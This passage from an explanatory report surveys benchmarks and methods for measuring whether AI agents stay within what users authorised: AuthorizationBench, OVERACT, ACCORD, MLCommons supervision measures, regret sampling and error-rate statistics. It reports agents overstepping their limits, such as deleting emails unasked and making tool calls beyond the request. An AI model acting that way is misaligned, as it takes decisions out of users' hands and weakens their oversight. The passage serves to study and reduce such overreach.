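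The models ranked in a similar order whichever student Pochampally used for comparison. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will get a particular user's wishes wrong.

### Overreach in complete tasks

Judging one action at a time also misses what an agent does on the way to finishing a task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but although she loses nothing important, it also archives and deletes some emails without her permission.

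The AuthorizationBench test has 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of overreach. Each task comes with an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. The test software leaves those actions possible, so it measures whether the agent holds back by itself. Every task was run with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 set-ups.

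Agents may overreach less in everyday use than in the test, because every test task included some pressure to overreach, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut. But the test counted only the unauthorised actions on its list, so it would have missed any others.

Agents overreached in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its limits. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to overreach overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to overreach more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a designer who tests only for attacks will miss much of it. Looking only for harm would also miss a lot, because over a third of the overreach caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

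Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of runs in which they did not. Consulting the user was associated with 40% lower odds of overreach after adjusting for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating this as proof that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice.

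The simulated user was also unusually reliable, because it had a list of the unauthorised actions and instructions to refuse any the agent proposed. Real people can be much less careful, as the experiment with a simulated day of errands showed.

### What the user allowed and what she wanted

An AI model graded the AuthorizationBench runs, and a person checked 100 of its decisions about overreach and disagreed with three. In one, a user had asked the AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. The person thought this went beyond the request, while the AI grader treated it as useful context.

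To describe such disagreements, *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the user's words authorise, what she would prefer, and what the law or an organisation's policy permits. Its benchmark measures the first, using 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. For example, an agent asked to "check my balance" needs to read the balance but not the transaction history.

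All seven models tested used more tools on average than the requests required. They used almost no extra tools when a request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary when it was vague. Annotators then reviewed 340 of the extra tool calls and judged whether a user would have wanted each one.

| Request | Unwanted | Neutral | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
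| Moderately specific | 79.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Vague | 63.9% | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| All | 71.2% | 17.0% | 11.8% |

Going beyond the literal request was usually unwelcome, but a designer who counted every extra call as unwanted would be wrong more than a third of the time when requests were vague. It is better to report unauthorised actions and unwanted actions separately. A passenger who told the agent to ask first may still be pleased that it bought her a lounge pass without asking, and she may be annoyed by a 5 a.m. flight that it was allowed to book.

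An agent's own explanation is a poor check on its tool use. In one experiment, models that had to justify each planned call used slightly more tools, at 2.42 times the minimum compared with 2.28 without justifications. Having the models also remove any calls they couldn't justify cut this to 1.68, but they then left out more of the calls they needed.

### Preferences that change during a task

A test with fixed answers assumes the user knows what she wants from the start. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel tasks in which a simulated user's preferences can emerge or change. In one example, a user booking a flight to New York forgets to give her dates, is flexible about layovers, and sets a budget that no flight meets. She realises she needs checked luggage only when the agent shows her a fare that includes it.

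The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. In the travel tasks, it scored 0.88 out of 1 on preferences the user had left out, 0.61 when it had to find an alternative to something unavailable, and 0.65 when a preference arose during the task. In the shopping tasks, it scored only 0.23 on preferences that arose during the task. Prompting models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. Newer models may do better, but the four kinds of preference are still useful for designing tests.

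*ACCORD* covers what people want to buy or book, but how much control they want can also change. A passenger may say "just book it" and then want to be consulted when she learns that the last seat is non-refundable. A designer can test whether an agent notices such a change by having a simulated user withdraw permission or lower a spending limit halfway through a task. Some of these changes should come just before the agent pays, when missing one would matter most.

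### Signs that users are reading the prompts

The way people use an agent can show whether they have the control its settings are meant to give them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, proposes classifying an agent by how people actually supervise it. If a bank requires an employee to approve every important action, but the logs show that employees accept everything by reflex, the draft would classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks and asks for help only when needed.

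The first four measures in this table come from their proposal, and the last is useful for agents that sometimes act alone.

| Measure | What it can show | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to approve | Whether the user had time to read the prompt | A long delay may mean she put her phone down |
| Share of proposals edited | Whether she considered the details she changed | Good proposals need few edits |
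| Share of proposals rejected | Whether she is willing to refuse | The rate depends on which actions trigger prompts |
| Catch rate on planted mistakes | Whether she notices a known error | Real errors may be easier or harder to spot |
| Actions quickly undone | Where the agent perhaps should have asked | Her plans may have changed |

Comparing a user with her own past behaviour helps with some of these problems. If a passenger's usual approval time for purchases falls from 12 seconds to 2 and the prompts haven't become shorter, she is probably reading less. Approving a $900 fare as quickly as a free seat change is also a bad sign.

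Planted mistakes give more direct evidence. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally showing people a wrong but harmless proposal and blocking it before it takes effect. The test with 1,053 testers used a similar method, but they were doing paid work in a test environment. A passenger should agree to such tests beforehand. The agent might then propose a flight on the wrong day. If she approved it, the agent would tell her at once that this was a test and it had bought nothing.

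A designer should plant few mistakes, since each one takes the user's time and may make her doubt good proposals. But a few tests give only a rough estimate of how often one person catches mistakes. If she catches 8 out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Combining results from many users can still show which kind of prompt works best.

Nobody has yet established how quick approvals must be, or how low the rejection rate must be, to show that someone has stopped paying attention. Hsu and colleagues say their thresholds need testing in the field, and they don't know whether how people handle planted mistakes predicts how they handle unusual real ones. They also want protections for workers, since an employer could use the same data to punish them.

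### Asking about regret

An agent may ask even an attentive user about the wrong decisions. To check, a designer can later go through a random sample of decisions with her, and ask whether she would have wanted a say in the ones the agent made alone and whether she would rather not have been asked about the others.

Suppose an agent made 180 decisions alone last month and sent the user 20 prompts, and the designer asks her about ten of each. The user would have wanted a say in one of the ten decisions and didn't need six of the ten prompts. Over the whole month, that suggests 18 missed questions and 12 needless prompts. The agent may be failing to ask more often than it asks needlessly, even if the user complains only about the prompts.

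With such a small sample, one different answer would change the estimate of missed questions by 18. The designer should therefore combine data from several months or many users before drawing conclusions about the agent as a whole. But if a user names a kind of decision she wants back, the agent should start asking her about it immediately.

Luck can also affect regret. A passenger whose flight was delayed may say she would have wanted to choose the flight herself, although nobody could have predicted the delay. To measure this effect, the designer can randomly assign users to be asked before or after they travel. If those asked afterwards report more regret, some of it probably comes from how the trip went.

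### Separating preference from inertia

Settings are weak evidence of what users prefer if most people never change them. A designer can measure the default's effect by assigning it at random. For example, half of new users could start with an agent that asks before buying a refundable ticket, and the other half with one that buys the ticket and then tells them. All users would know which setting they have and could switch with one tap.

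After three months, 20% of the first group have switched to automatic buying, and 30% of the second have switched to being asked. If the groups are alike and nobody switches just to defy the default, the results suggest that:

- 30% of users want to be asked, whichever setting they start with.
- 20% want automatic buying, whichever setting they start with.
- 50% keep the setting they are given.

If a company started everyone on automatic buying, 70% of its users would keep it. The company might conclude that 70% prefer it, when only 20% would have switched to it if it weren't the default. A company that changes the default for all new users at once can't make the comparison that would reveal this.

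The 50% who keep either setting may be indifferent, or may have a preference but not bother to act on it. Requiring a third random group to choose a setting before they start could help show which. If 60% of that group choose to be asked, about 30 of the 50 percentage points would come from people who prefer being asked but would have left automatic buying on. This assumes that having to choose doesn't change what people want.

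Such an experiment is reasonable for tickets that users can cancel for free, but it would be wrong to assign people at random to automatic purchases they can't undo.

### Testing the fit to each user

Good average results don't show that an agent adapts to anyone. It may have found one policy that suits most people. To test for adaptation, a designer can compare the agent's predictions for each user with the best single policy for everyone:

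1. Ask each user to consider 40 realistic actions carefully and say which ones she would want a say in.
2. Give the agent her answers to 30 of them and hold back the other ten, which should come from a different trip.
3. Have the agent decide whether to ask her about each of those ten.
4. Use everyone's first 30 answers to find the best single policy, with a separate setting for each kind of task.
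5. Score the agent and the single policy on the answers held back.

Using a different trip matters because otherwise the agent could do well by recognising near-copies of actions it has already seen. Answers that users have thought about are also better evidence than logged approvals.

The score should reflect how much each mistake matters. Suppose 100 users each face a decision about a refundable ticket, and half want a say. The penalty is 1 point for asking a user who doesn't want a say and 4 points for not asking one who does.

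| Policy | Correct decisions | Needless questions | Missed questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask nobody | 50% | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Personal predictions, 80% accurate for both groups | 80% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Personal predictions, 90% accurate for both groups | 90% | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The predictions that are right 80% of the time look much better than asking everyone, but they leave users no better off. In this example, personalisation helps only if it is more than 80% accurate.

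The comparison also needs a strong single policy. Wu and colleagues built a predictor of what people would share. A policy with a separate answer for each kind of data would probably have been harder for it to beat than a policy of always sharing.

Another check is to swap users' profiles. If the agent predicts a passenger's answers just as well from a stranger's profile, it isn't using the information in hers. The designer should also report how many users would have been better off with the single policy, because an agent can do well on average and still consistently get one group's wishes wrong.

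### How many error-free actions are enough

Rare mistakes are hard to rule out. If an agent makes a mistake with probability p, its chance of completing n independent actions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no mistakes, the designer can find the highest error rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent takes a large number of actions, n, without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 100 actions without a mistake, the error rate could still be about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one mistake.

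Pochampally ran 268 tests in which a simulated user refused an action, and no model went ahead with it. By a slightly more cautious formula, the error rate could still be as high as 1.41% across all models, or 6.64% for a single family of models, which had about 54 tests.

Those limits would be too low for new kinds of task, because the tests reused 12 task templates. Repeated actions by the same user cause a similar problem. If each user contributes m actions and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the number of independent actions is roughly

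n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 30 users each contribute 100 actions, and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 actions are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. A test with no mistakes would then show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.1%, rather than below the 0.1% that 3,000 independent actions would support.

The test also has to use actions where the agent could have made the mistake. If users wanted a say in only 60 of the 3,000 actions, finding no missed questions shows only that the agent misses at most about 5% of the questions it should ask. Thousands of correct seat changes give almost no evidence about how the agent handles payments, so the designer should deliberately include more payments in the test.

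No passenger will make 3,000 bookings, so evidence about rare mistakes has to come from many users and from simulations. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a change to the model, its tools or its permissions can invalidate that evidence. If a designer can't repeat enough tests after an update, the agent should keep asking before it makes payments the passenger can't undo, and software outside the model should cap the agent's spending.
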